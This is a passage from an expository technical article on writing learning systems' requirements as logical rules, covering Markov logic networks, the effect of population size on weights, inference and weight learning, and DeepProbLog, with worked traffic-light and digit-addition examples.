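# Specifying the behaviour of learning systems in logic: statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI

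## What does it mean to specify a learning system's behaviour in logic?

Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI are branches of artificial intelligence that combine logic with machine learning. Statistical relational learning describes objects and their relations in logical statements and attaches probabilities or weights to those statements. Neuro-symbolic AI combines logic with neural networks. In both, a designer can write part of what a learning system must do as rules that other people can read. A *specification* is an explicit statement, such as these rules, of which behaviour a system may, must or should preferably show.

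A network that has only learned from examples comes with no such statement. Training adjusts a large number of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples, and no single weight amounts to "never drive through a red light". If the network stops at red lights, it does so because stopping fitted the examples. An engineer who wants to check the rule, or change it for ambulances, has no written rule to inspect or edit. Julien Girard-Satabin of the French Atomic Energy Commission made a similar point at a seminar documented in *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025). He argued that the dataset, the architecture, the objective and the intended goal define a learned system's specification only implicitly, and that nobody can formalise them. This slightly overstates the case, since an architecture is a formal object, but nobody can tell from the architecture how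 the network will behave.

ROAD-R, a driving dataset, shows how much this matters in practice. It is the main example in *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), and it has 22 videos of about eight minutes each, 41 possible labels, and 243 logical requirements about which labels can go together. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. Researchers trained six video-recognition networks on the data in the standard way. Each network gives every label a number between 0 and 1 and returns the labels above some threshold. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions broke at least one requirement. One network labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

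A prediction counts towards the 89% if it breaks even one of the 243 requirements. Some of the human annotations also broke the requirements, by marking a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing. Still, some violations were to be expected, because the networks never had access to the requirements.

A more accurate model does not necessarily violate fewer logical constraints. In a second experiment, Giunchiglia, Imrie and their co-authors predicted patients' risk of diabetes over one to ten years, with a separate model for each horizon. A person's ten-year risk cannot be lower than their five-year risk, yet the neural networks violated this kind of constraint at least once for over 99% of patients. Logistic regression and random forests, two simpler methods, did so for around 20%. The random forests had the worst accuracy at the five-year horizon and the fewest violations.

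### Rules and possible worlds

Take the rule "if the light is red, do not go". In first-order logic, the standard formal language for objects, their properties and their relations, it reads:

∀x (Red(x) ⇒ ¬Go(x))

Here ∀x means "for every x", ⇒ means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". Red and Go are *predicates*, symbols for a property or a relation. Red(x) is true when light x is red, and Go(x) is true when the car drives past light x. A predicate can also relate two objects, as in Friends(x, y). Replacing every variable with a named object gives a *ground instance*, so at a single junction the rule becomes Red(light) ⇒ ¬Go(light). *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic* (Domingos and Lowd, 2019) defines a *possible world* as an assignment of true or false to every ground instance of every predicate.

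One light and two predicates make four worlds. Suppose that a network looks at a camera image and gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "go" a probability of 0.6, and treat the two as independent, so that the probabilities multiply:

| Red(light) | Go(light) | Does the world obey the rule? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| true | false | yes | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
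| false | true | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| false | false | yes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |

The rule forbids the most likely of the four worlds. A system that returns every label with a probability above 0.5 would return both "red" and "go".

The rule "if the light is red, the car does not go" allows a car to wait forever at a green light, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. A designer who wants the car to move has to write a further rule. The original rule also implies that if the car goes, the light is not red. It is equivalent to ¬Red(light) ∨ ¬Go(light), "the light is not red or the car does not go", which is true if either half is true. A network can therefore satisfy it by lowering the value it assigns to "go", as the designer intended, or by lowering the value it assigns to "red", which would be disastrous.

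A formula of this shape, a string of statements or negated statements joined by "or", is a *clause*. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) writes clauses with conclusions on the left and conditions on the right, as in "alarm ← burglary", and distinguishes two ways to use them. A program can treat a clause as a step in a proof, and derive "alarm" once it has "burglary", or as a constraint, and look for worlds in which all the clauses are true. The red-light rule suits the constraint reading because it has no conclusion and only rules out its conditions, red and go, being true together.

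So far the rule has been a *hard rule*, which excludes every world that breaks it. Hard rules are a poor fit for most knowledge. Domingos and Lowd give "smoking causes cancer" and "friends of friends are friends" as examples of formulas that are often true and sometimes false. If the smoking rule were hard, any data containing a smoker without cancer would have probability zero. A *soft rule* carries a weight instead, and a world that breaks it is penalised in proportion to that weight, becoming less probable but still possible. In their example the smoking rule has weight 1.5 and the friendship rule 0.7, so breaking the smoking rule once lowers a world's probability more than breaking the friendship rule once.

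The number of worlds grows very quickly with the number of objects. Ten lights give 4¹⁰ worlds, a little over a million, of which 3¹⁰ = 59,049 obey the red-light rule everywhere. The number grows even faster with relations, because Friends(x, y) has a ground instance for every ordered pair of people. Ten people give 100 ground instances, and therefore 2¹⁰⁰ worlds. No computer can list that many, and much of the technical work in both fields goes into avoiding having to list them.

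### What a rule can constrain

The simplest rules fix one output from facts about the input, such as "if the patient has these symptoms, predict this disease". Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, note that researchers studied such rules first, probably because engineers still built many classifiers by hand and plenty were available.

Other rules relate several outputs to one another, whatever the input. Every shark is a fish, and no shark is a trout, so a network that labels an image "shark" must also label it "fish" and must not label it "trout". Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, show how to write the common requirement that exactly one label be true as one clause ¬A ∨ ¬B for each pair of labels, plus one clause requiring at least one label to be true. For a light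 that shows red, amber or green one at a time, this takes four clauses and allows three of the eight possible worlds. The red-light rule also relates outputs, since the network produces both the 0.8 and the 0.6. If a reliable signal from the junction supplied the colour instead, the same rule would constrain only "go".

Rules can also constrain sequences of actions. "At a red light, stop, and stay stopped until it turns green" is true or false of a stretch of time, not of a single camera frame. Temporal logics express such rules by assigning values to symbols over a sequence of moments. Some of these rules can be checked one moment at a time. For example, "never go on red" holds over an hour if it holds at each instant. The "until" rule can't be checked this way, because whether going is allowed now depends on what happened before, so the system needs some memory of it.

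### Where a rule can enter

A designer can put a rule in the probability model. In a Markov logic network, for example, weighted formulas define the probability of every possible world. If the probabilities are calculated exactly, this guarantees that a world that breaks a hard rule has probability zero, and that one that breaks a soft rule has a lower probability than it otherwise would.

The rule can instead enter the training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, a tutorial from 2026, give the general form:

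loss = (error on the task) + λ × (total violation of the rules)

where λ sets the price of a violation. Expect a tendency to obey and no promise. Training minimises the sum, so it can accept some violation in exchange for a better fit, and even a perfect score on the training images leaves open what the network will output for a new one. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints*, make the same objection to penalty methods in general.

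A third option is to add a constraint layer, a final layer that changes the network's outputs so that they satisfy the rules. The designer can then expect every output to satisfy the rules, even on new inputs. Such a layer can usually handle only certain kinds of rules.

Finally, a shield can apply the rule from outside the finished system. It blocks or reweights an agent's actions according to a safety specification, and it should stop forbidden actions as long as its information about the situation is correct. If the camera network classifies a red light as green, a shield that relies on that classification lets the car through.

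*Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) mainly distinguishes methods that encourage compliance (loss penalties and rewards) from methods that enforce it (explicit layers and shields). It adds that any enforcement guarantee applies to the formal specification, and covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it and the symbols keep their meaning. Shields also depend on assumptions about the environment, and reasoning over longer horizons can require much more computation.

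Rules are also useful outside the model. Giunchiglia, Imrie and their co-authors propose that designers write requirements before anyone collects data, so that annotators cannot enter impossible labels and testers have definite criteria to test against. This is standard practice in software engineering, where late requirements are known to be costly. They also expect requirements to change during development, which is another reason to keep them in a form people can edit.

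### How the two fields developed

Belle and colleagues trace the idea of combining learning with a symbolic language to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, but logical and statistical AI were largely separate for decades afterwards. Domingos and Lowd describe complementary weaknesses in the two approaches. Logic was too brittle for noisy data, and the probabilistic models of the time worked over a fixed set of variables, so a model of a social network of fifty people could not be applied to a network of sixty without new work by hand.

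Probabilistic logic programs were an early way to combine logic with probability. They are logic programs in which each fact is annotated with the probability that it is true. In the 1990s, David Poole introduced them and Taisuke Sato supplied the first algorithm for learning them. The wider field of statistical relational learning took shape from around 2000 to 2007. Probabilistic relational models and Bayesian logic programs extended Bayesian networks, in which arrows lead from causes to effects, to objects and relations. Markov logic networks (2006) did the same for models without arrows, and ProbLog (2007) became a standard language for probabilistic logic programs.

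KBANN, a method for combining neural networks with logic that Jude Shavlik and Geoffrey Towell published in 1989, turned a set of rules into a network. Known facts became input neurons, intermediate conclusions became hidden neurons, and final conclusions became output neurons. The method then added and connected extra neurons, perturbed the weights slightly and trained the network on examples. KBANN could not handle rules that depend on each other in a circle. Artur d'Avila Garcez and Gerson Zaverucha's CIL²P (1999) could, and they proved that the network it builds from a logic program computes that program's intended meaning. Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz report that training often corrupted KBANN's initial rules, so writing a rule into the starting weights does not guarantee that the network will still follow it after training.

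The two communities had much the same goal but, as Marra, Dumančić and their co-authors remark with some surprise, very little contact. Statistical relational researchers insisted on clear logical meaning and tractable calculation, and mostly used simple parameters, while neural-symbolic researchers wanted methods that scale and were less strict about what the logic meant. DeepProbLog (2018) combined the two approaches by letting a neural network supply the probabilities in a ProbLog program. In 2020, Luc De Raedt, Dumančić and colleagues surveyed the two fields together in *From Statistical Relational to Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*. At the 2025 seminar, De Raedt summed up neuro-symbolic AI as logic plus probability plus neural networks.

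### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Definitions of neuro-symbolic AI vary considerably in breadth. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as the family of methods that combine symbolic and subsymbolic techniques to learn from data and reason logically. Henry Kautz's well-known list of six types is even broader. Its first type, as *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) reproduces it, is the standard way of doing language processing with deep learning. On that reading, every chatbot counts as neuro-symbolic, so the term is of little use for identifying systems with readable rules.

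*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) gives a stricter and more exact definition. Its neuro-symbolic model consists of a logical language, a set of worlds, a semantics that gives each formula a value in each world, and a *belief function* that assigns each world a weight, typically using a neural network. Inference multiplies the formula's value by the belief in each world and adds up the results (or integrates, when there are infinitely many worlds). For the red-light rule, the logical value is 1 in the three permitted worlds and 0 in the forbidden one, so the sum is 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.52, which is the probability that the network's outputs obey the rule. The result also depends on the semantics. Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic, which treats 0.8 and 0.6 as degrees of truth, gives the same rule the value min(1, 1 − 0.8 + 0.4) = 0.6.

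Removing the neural network from the definition while keeping probabilistic beliefs gives a definition of statistical relational AI, which is a good reason to treat the two fields together. An ordinary language model does not meet the neuro-symbolic definition. Its inputs and outputs are symbols in the everyday sense, but it has no formula with a defined truth value for its computation to use. The boundary is not entirely sharp, because De Smet and De Raedt include some systems whose semantics is itself a neural computation, and they concede that this leaves open what makes a system really symbolic.

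Networks trained with a rule in the loss are hard to classify. De Smet and De Raedt count semantic loss, the method of Xu and colleagues, as neuro-symbolic, and during training it clearly is. After training, the designer can discard the formula without changing how the network runs. In the sense that matters for a specification, a system is neuro-symbolic only if a network and symbols with a defined meaning jointly determine its output, and the deployed network does not meet that definition.

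## How does a Markov logic network turn weighted rules into probabilities?

A Markov logic network (MLN) is a set of first-order formulas, each with a weight. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, introduced it as a way to soften logic. Its formulas are soft rules, and each further ground instance that a world breaks makes that world less probable. The formulas need not name any particular objects. Once somebody supplies the objects, such as the traffic lights on a route, the MLN gives every possible world x the probability

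P(x) = exp(Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x)) / Z

Here wᵢ is the weight of the i-th formula, and nᵢ(x) is the number of its ground instances that are true in world x. The sum is therefore the total weight of all the ground instances true in x. The exponential function turns this total into a positive number, and each extra unit of weight multiplies that number by e, about 2.72. Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of these numbers over all possible worlds, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

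Take one light and the rule "if the light is red, do not go" with weight 1.5. Three of the four worlds obey the rule, and each gets exp(1.5) = 4.48. The world in which the light is red and the car goes gets exp(0) = 1. Z is then 3 × 4.48 + 1 = 14.45, so the forbidden world has probability 0.07 and each of the others has 0.31. If the light is known to be red, only two worlds remain, Z cancels, and for any weight w

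P(go given red) = 1 / (1 + e^w)

At w = 1.5 this is 0.18. At w = 0 it is 0.5, because a rule without weight has no effect.

Richardson and Domingos assume, among other simplifications, that no objects exist beyond those on the list. If the perception system has missed a pedestrian, a safety rule therefore has no ground instance for that person, and nothing in the model makes the car less likely to go.

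### Ordinary logic as a limiting case

Richardson and Domingos prove that an MLN reduces to ordinary logic as the weights become infinite. Suppose that at least one world satisfies all the rules and that every rule has the same weight w. If the rules have k ground instances in total, a world that satisfies all of them has probability e^(kw)/Z, while any other world has probability at most e^((k−1)w)/Z, which is smaller by a factor of e^w. As w tends to infinity, the probability of each world that breaks a rule tends to 0, and the remaining worlds share the probability equally. A formula therefore follows logically from the rules exactly when its probability tends to 1. In the example with one light, the probability of each of the three permitted worlds tends to 1/3, and P(go given red) tends to 0.

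The theorem holds only if all the rules can be true together. Suppose the designer adds the rule "go" and gives it the same growing weight. Only one world satisfies both rules, the one in which the light is not red and the car goes, and its probability approaches 1 as the weight grows. If the camera then shows that the light is red, no remaining world satisfies both rules, and the car goes with probability 0.5, however large the weight. To make the red-light rule take precedence, the designer has to make it a hard rule and leave the "go" rule soft.

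### What a weight means

Most MLNs contain several soft rules, and when two of them conflict, the probability of following one depends on the weight of the other. For example, a designer could keep the red-light rule at weight 1.5 and add the formula Go(x), a preference for going, with weight 2. At a red light, going satisfies only Go(x) and stopping satisfies only the red-light rule, so P(go given red) = e²/(e² + e^1.5) = 0.62. The car now goes at red lights more often than it stops, even though the red-light rule has not changed.

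| Weight of the red-light rule | P(go given red), rule alone | P(go given red), with a preference of 2 for going |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |

Richardson and Domingos define a formula's weight as the *log-odds* (the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities) between a world where the formula is true and a world where it is false, other things being equal. But formulas often share predicates, so changing the truth of one changes the truth of others, and you can't calculate the probability that a formula is true from its weight alone. The parameters of a Bayesian network are probabilities, but its designer has to give every dependency a direction and avoid cycles, which is awkward when objects influence each other.

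The camera network's estimates can also enter an MLN as weights. A probability of 0.8 for "red" corresponds to a weight of 1.39 on Red(light), and 0.6 for "go" to a weight of 0.41 on Go(light). Without the rule, these two weights give the forbidden world the same probability as before, 0.48. Adding the rule at weight 1.5 lowers this to 0.17, and the most probable world, at 0.51, is now the one in which the light is red and the car stops. The probability of "go" falls from 0.6 to 0.36. The probability of "red" also falls, from 0.8 to 0.68, because worlds in which the light is not red satisfy the rule too. A hard rule would lower it further, to 0.62. If the designer wants the rule to affect only the driving, the colour has to be entered as a known fact.

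### Why the number of objects matters

Each new object adds ground instances, and each ground instance adds its weight. Take the rule "if a pedestrian is present, do not go", with one ground instance per pedestrian and a weight of 0.5, alongside the same preference of 2 for going. With n pedestrians present, the log-odds of going are 2 − 0.5n:

| Pedestrians present | Log-odds of going | P(go) |
|---|---|---|
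| 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −3 | 0.05 |

A designer who tested this rule on crowded crossings would think it worked, but on a quiet street the car would usually drive at the one person in front of it.

The designer could instead define a single predicate that is true when at least one pedestrian is present, and attach the 0.5 to that. P(go) would then be 0.82 for any number of pedestrians. The two versions forbid the same behaviour as hard rules, but as soft rules they give different probabilities when there are two or more pedestrians. Poole, Buchman and colleagues make the general point in *Aggregation and Population Growth* that choices that are arbitrary in a model without relations commit a relational model to a particular way of adapting to population change.

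Richardson and Domingos regard counting exceptions as an advantage. They criticise an earlier method for making a world with one exception to "smoking causes cancer" as unlikely as a world where every smoker is an exception. They are surely right about statistical regularities, but a safety rule is different because one pedestrian is enough reason to stop.

People can also affect the result when nobody knows where they are. If the MLN includes ten people and contains no evidence about whether any of them is at the crossing, P(go) is 0.45. With twenty people, it is 0.08. This happens because a stationary car satisfies the rule for every person, wherever they are, so the worlds in which it stays put have more total weight. Weitkämper (2021), in *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression models*, proves that for rules of this form, as the number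 of people grows, the probability of going tends to 0 and the probability that any given person is present tends to 1/2, whatever the positive weight of the rule.

Researchers have known about this problem since at least 2010, when Jain, Barthels and Beetz, in *Adaptive Markov Logic Networks*, questioned whether a fixed set of weights can express a general principle across different sets of objects. Poole, Buchman and colleagues, in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, then showed that in some classes of models the effect of population size follows the same pattern for all numerical settings, so no choice of weights removes it. *Slice Normalized Dynamic Markov Logic Networks* deals with the case where the objects are time points and the training and test data cover different numbers of them.

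#### Rules that are safe from the problem

Jaeger and Schulte (2018), in *Inference, Learning, and Population Size*, connect the problem to a property from statistics called *projectivity*. A model is projective if its predictions about a group of objects stay the same however many other objects the model contains. In their example, predictions about a Facebook group with 100 members should not change if Facebook gains another 1,000 users about whom nothing specific is known. Projectivity also saves computation, because only the objects mentioned in a question are needed to answer it.

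Jaeger and Schulte prove that an MLN is projective if, within each formula, all the predicates have exactly the same variables. Red(x) ⇒ ¬Go(x) passes this test, so adding lights elsewhere in the city has no effect on this one. The pedestrian rule fails because it connects many people to one decision, and "friends have similar smoking habits" fails because it connects Friends(x, y) to Smokes(x). In an MLN that passes the test, a person's properties are independent of that person's relations to others, but dependencies between the two are the main reason for using a relational model. Jaeger and Schulte concede that they do not know whether the permitted class contains many practically relevant models.

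Even a rule that passes the test may not hold for every light. At weight 1.5, and with no other rules, a single light is in a permitted state with probability 0.93. The probability that all the lights are in permitted states is 0.49 for ten lights and below 0.001 for a hundred. Raising it to 0.99 for a hundred lights would take a weight of about 8.1. Koponen (2025), in *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks*, proves a related result for a rule that says an object is not connected to all of a certain number of others. The probability that this rule holds everywhere tends to 1 as the weight grows if the number of objects is fixed, but for any fixed weight it tends to 0 as the number of objects grows.

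#### Proposed repairs

Jain and colleagues proposed making each weight a function of features of the situation, such as the number of objects, and learning these functions from data. Jaeger and Schulte point out a limit to this approach. They construct an MLN for which no weight lets a model of two objects reproduce the predictions that a larger model makes about the same two objects.

Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Aware Markov Logic Networks*, divide each weight by a scaling factor. For each predicate in a formula, they count how many ground instances of the formula can involve one ground instance of that predicate, and the largest count is the scaling factor. In the pedestrian rule, the ground instances for all the people listed involve the same decision to go, so the factor is the number of people listed. If everyone listed is present, P(go) is now 0.82 for one person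 and for ten. But if one person out of ten is present, that person contributes only 0.05, and P(go) rises to 0.88. The scaled rule depends on the share of people who are present, which makes little sense for a rule about not hitting people. Weitkämper argues that this dependence suits some purposes, such as training on a random sample of a larger dataset.

Weitkämper also proves that scaling does not always restore the influence of the weights. In the pedestrian example, the divided weight becomes so small that the probability of any given person being present still tends to 1/2. The problem is that a formula has a single weight, while its predicates can have very different numbers of connections, so a divisor that suits one predicate is wrong for another. As an alternative, he uses *relational logistic regression*, a model by Kazemi, Buchman and colleagues (*Relational Logistic Regression*)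 in which influence runs in only one direction. Each weight then affects one predicate, and the scaling has one obvious form. He also gives an algorithm that calculates the limiting probabilities from the weights.

Such models, however, cannot easily describe mutual influence. Koponen's example is flu, where each person's chance of being ill depends on how many others are ill. An MLN can express this, but she proves that lifted Bayesian networks, a common class of one-directional models, cannot when having flu is the only predicate. She also proves that weights still determine the behaviour in the limit in MLNs with a single one-place predicate and no quantifiers. No known scaling keeps the weights relevant in every case, and she asks what would make any particular scaling the right one. The objection is fair, because a scaling that restores a weight's influence may not give it the influence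 the designer intended.

It is less clear how often the problem matters in practice. Domingos and Lowd report that MLNs are usually quite robust to changes in size, largely because the number of relations per object varies much less than the number of objects. Mittal and colleagues trained three kinds of model on artificial populations of 20 to 100 people and had them predict smoking and cancer in populations of 50 to 1,000. On the large populations, the accuracy of standard MLNs and of Jain's version dropped drastically, while that of the scaled version dropped much less. However, the rules that generated this data give a person about 16 friends on average in a population of 100 and about 120 in a population of 1,000, and real friendships do not increase that way. The experiment therefore shows what happens when relations per object grow sharply with the population, but not how often they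 do. A designer can check for this growth by comparing the number of relations per object in the training data and in the intended use.

### Calculating the probabilities

Z is a sum over all possible worlds, and no known method computes it efficiently in every case. If all the rules have the same very large weight w, and k ground instances in total, then dividing Z by e^(kw) gives approximately the number of worlds that obey every rule, because each of those worlds contributes 1 and the others contribute almost nothing. For the red-light rule the result is 3 + e^(−w), just above 3. A method for computing Z could therefore be used to count the solutions to any set of logical conditions. Counting problems of this kind are *#P-complete*, so they are at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and no efficient method is known for that problem either.

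Z can be much easier to compute in special cases. Separate lights do not affect one another under the red-light rule, so Z for ten lights is the Z for one light raised to the tenth power. *Lifted inference* saves work by treating interchangeable objects as a group. With a thousand unobserved pedestrians, only the number present matters, so the calculation covers 1,001 cases instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Domingos and Lowd report that in favourable cases, calculations over millions of objects take no longer than calculations over hundreds. Information about individuals reduces the savings, because a pedestrian with a known position is no longer interchangeable with the rest. When too little symmetry is left, the method uses sampling for part of the sum.

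Richardson and Domingos use *Gibbs sampling*, which estimates probabilities without computing Z. The method starts from some possible world and goes through the ground instances of the predicates, such as Red(light) and Go(light), one at a time. For each instance, it holds everything else fixed and draws a new truth value at random, with odds that depend only on the ground rules that contain it. At a red light, with weights of 1.5 and 2, it sets Go(light) to true with probability 0.62. After many rounds, the share of rounds in which a statement was true approximates its probability.

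Strong rules can stop this method from moving between possible worlds. If exactly one of red, amber and green must be true, the sampler cannot get from red to green by changing one value at a time, because every intermediate world is forbidden. Richardson and Domingos avoid this by changing all the values in such a group in a single step. They also start several runs from high-probability worlds. Even with these changes, sampling is a poor way to certify safety. Their runs had at most 500,000 rounds, and a one-in-a-million violation would probably not appear in a run that long.

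*MaxWalkSAT* finds a good starting world by searching for the one with the greatest total weight. It repeatedly picks a broken clause and changes one of its truth values, usually the one that raises the total weight most and sometimes a random one. Z is the same for every world, so the search can ignore it. The world with the greatest total weight is the *most probable assignment*, which is often all an application needs. But local search can stop at a world that is only better than its neighbours, so it may miss the best world or break a hard rule. *Probabilistic soft logic*, another way to use weighted rules, avoids getting stuck like this by allowing truth values between 0 and 1. The search is then a convex problem, in which a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

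### Learning the weights

Few designers could say whether a rule's weight should be 1.5 or 2.5, so programs usually learn the weights from data. For each rule, the program compares the number of true ground instances in the data with the number expected under the current model. It raises the weight if the data contains more and lowers it if the data contains fewer. The likelihood of the data has no local maxima below the global one, so this leads to the best weights as long as the counts are right.

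Suppose that drivers in the data went at 5 of 100 red lights, and that the model is given the colour of each light. With a weight of 1.5 on the red-light rule, the model predicts 82 stops instead of the observed 95, so learning raises the weight to 2.94, the natural logarithm of 95/5. If the model also includes a preference for going, and drivers went at 88 of 100 green lights, that preference gets a weight of about 2, and the red-light rule needs a weight of 4.94 to predict the same 95 stops. The weight of a rule therefore depends on the other rules in the model as well as on how often drivers obey it.

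The learned weight reflects how drivers behave, including those who run red lights, but a specification is meant to define how they should behave. Richardson and Domingos offer a method better suited to specification, in which the designer states how often each formula should hold and the program learns weights from these frequencies as if they had been observed.

Computing the expected count is slow because it requires inference at every step of training. Richardson and Domingos instead maximise the *pseudo-likelihood*, which multiplies together the probability of each ground instance of a predicate given the true values of its neighbours in the data. This requires neither Z nor sampling. In their experiment, training with pseudo-likelihood took 16 minutes, while training by sampling had not converged after 24 hours and would, they estimated, take between 20 and 400 days. Domingos and Lowd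 warn that pseudo-likelihood can give poor results when a prediction depends on a long chain of unknown facts, since training always supplies the true values of the neighbours. If the designer knows in advance which facts will be given and which the model must predict, they recommend maximising the probability of the facts to be predicted given the others.

### A test on a university department

Richardson and Domingos tested their method on a dataset, now known as UW-CSE, about the computer science department at the University of Washington. It contains 3,380 facts about 2,707 people, publications, courses and other objects. Four volunteers from the department, who had not seen the data, wrote 96 formulas, such as "students are not professors" and "each student has at most one advisor". Many of the formulas have exceptions, and no possible world satisfies all of them.

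The task was to predict who advises whom. The researchers split the department into five research areas, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each area. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of predicted pairs that are real, and recall is the share of real pairs that the system finds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the proportion of candidate pairs that are real, which is very low here.

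| System | All other facts known | Student and professor status unknown |
|---|---|---|
| MLN with the volunteers' formulas | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| The formulas alone | 0.059 | 0.048 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Bayesian network | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The most informative comparison is with the formulas alone. The formulas contradict each other, so in ordinary logic any statement follows from them. The researchers therefore considered only the worlds that satisfy as many ground clauses as possible and calculated the share of these worlds in which a given pair was advisor and student. They note that this is equivalent to an MLN in which all weights are equal and infinite. The two systems have the same formulas, so the difference between 0.059 and 0.215 comes from giving each formula its own finite weight.

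The comparison with naive Bayes and the Bayesian network, two purely statistical methods, is weaker evidence because these methods cannot use relations directly. The researchers had to summarise the relations in up to 148 hand-designed attributes, and better attributes might have given better results. A score of 0.215 is also low in absolute terms, which the researchers attribute partly to a database too incomplete to identify most of the advisors. Adding clauses that a program had found in the data lowered the score to 0.152. The experiment supports weighting imperfect rules over treating them all as equally strict, but it covers a single department and predates modern neural networks, so it doesn't show how MLNs compare with deep learning.

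### What researchers have used MLNs for

By 2019, according to Domingos and Lowd, researchers had used MLNs to label web pages, predict the functions and interactions of proteins, match the concepts of different databases and translate sentences into logical form. One system grouped millions of extracted statements into thousands of concepts and relations in a few hours. The information-extraction system DeepDive builds on Tuffy, an MLN program that stores the ground instances in a database. Researchers have since built guards for language models on MLNs.

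In most of these applications the rules describe what is probably true, and an occasional violation does little harm. Choosing an action also requires a measure of how bad each outcome is. Domingos and Lowd describe an extension called *Markov logic decision networks*, which attach a utility to each formula as well as a weight and select the actions with the highest expected utility. A designer could then give running a red light a very large negative utility without claiming that it is improbable.

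## How can a logic program and a neural network form one model?

In ProbLog, a language for probabilistic logic programs, the number attached to a fact is the probability that the fact is true, whereas the effect of a weight in a Markov logic network depends on the other formulas. Neural classifiers also output probabilities, so DeepProbLog can take these numbers from a network. The network classifies the raw input, and the program calculates everything else from the network's probabilities.

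### Facts with probabilities

A ProbLog program consists of facts, each with a probability, and rules, each with a single conclusion. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, use a burglar alarm as their example. A shortened version is:

```
0.1 :: burglary.
0.2 :: earthquake.
0.5 :: hears_alarm(mary).
alarm :- burglary.
alarm :- earthquake.
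calls(X) :- alarm, hears_alarm(X).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The facts are independent of one another, and the rules have no exceptions. Each of the three facts can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. In each world, anything that follows from the true facts by the rules is also true, and everything else is false.

The world with a burglary, no earthquake and Mary in earshot has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. Mary also calls when she is in earshot and there is only an earthquake (0.09) or both events occur (0.01), so she calls with probability 0.14. The probabilities of the eight worlds already add up to 1, so ProbLog does not need the partition function of a Markov logic network.

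### Letting a network supply the probabilities

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, added the *neural predicate* to ProbLog, a predicate whose probabilities come from a neural network. The usual test is to add two handwritten digits, which takes two lines:

```
nn(classifier, [Image], D, [0,...,9]) :: digit(Image, D).
addition(A, B, Sum) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), Sum is M + N.
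```

In the first line, the network "classifier" assigns an image a probability for each of the ten digits, exactly one of which is true in any world. The second line defines addition. DeepProbLog runs the network on both images and inserts the resulting probabilities, which gives an ordinary ProbLog program.

Suppose that the network classifies the first image as "1" with probability 0.9 or "7" with 0.1, and the second as "2" with 0.8 or "3" with 0.2:

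| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 7 | 2 | 9 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The training data contains pairs of images and their sums, but no labels for single digits. If the label for this pair is 3, training adjusts the network to raise the probability of that sum, currently 0.72. Adding 0.01 to the probability of "1" raises it by 0.008, and adding 0.01 to the probability of "2" raises it by 0.009. Adding probability to "7" or "3" does not raise it. Since the probabilities for each image must add up to 1, training moves some from "7" to "1" and from "3" to "2". A label of 10 would move probability in the opposite direction.

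An untrained network gives every digit about the same probability, so a label of 3 fits four pairs equally well (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0). Other examples can resolve this ambiguity, since a sum of 0 requires two zeros and a sum of 18 requires two nines. Once the network can recognise zeros, a sum of 1 identifies the ones, and so on. But labels on the final result do not always determine the digits. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third image, the network learned to classify every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

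In the original task, Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with a convolutional network, a standard image classifier, that had to choose directly among the 19 possible sums. With 30,000 training pairs, DeepProbLog got 97.2% of the sums right and the convolutional network 93.5%. With 3,000 pairs the scores were 92.2% and 78.3%, and with 300 pairs they were 67.2% and 23.6%, although DeepProbLog's results at that size varied widely between runs. The convolutional network had to learn addition as well as digits, so the experiment measures how much data a correct program can replace, but not how DeepProbLog would perform on tasks for which nobody can write the program.

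### Compiling the program into a circuit

*Weighted model counting* means adding up the probabilities of all the possible worlds in which a formula is true. The alarm example did this by listing the worlds, which is impractical for larger programs. ProbLog computes the sum without listing them, in four steps.

1. It grounds the program, working backwards from the question and keeping only the ground instances that matter. To find the probability that two digits add up to 1, it keeps only the digits 0 and 1.
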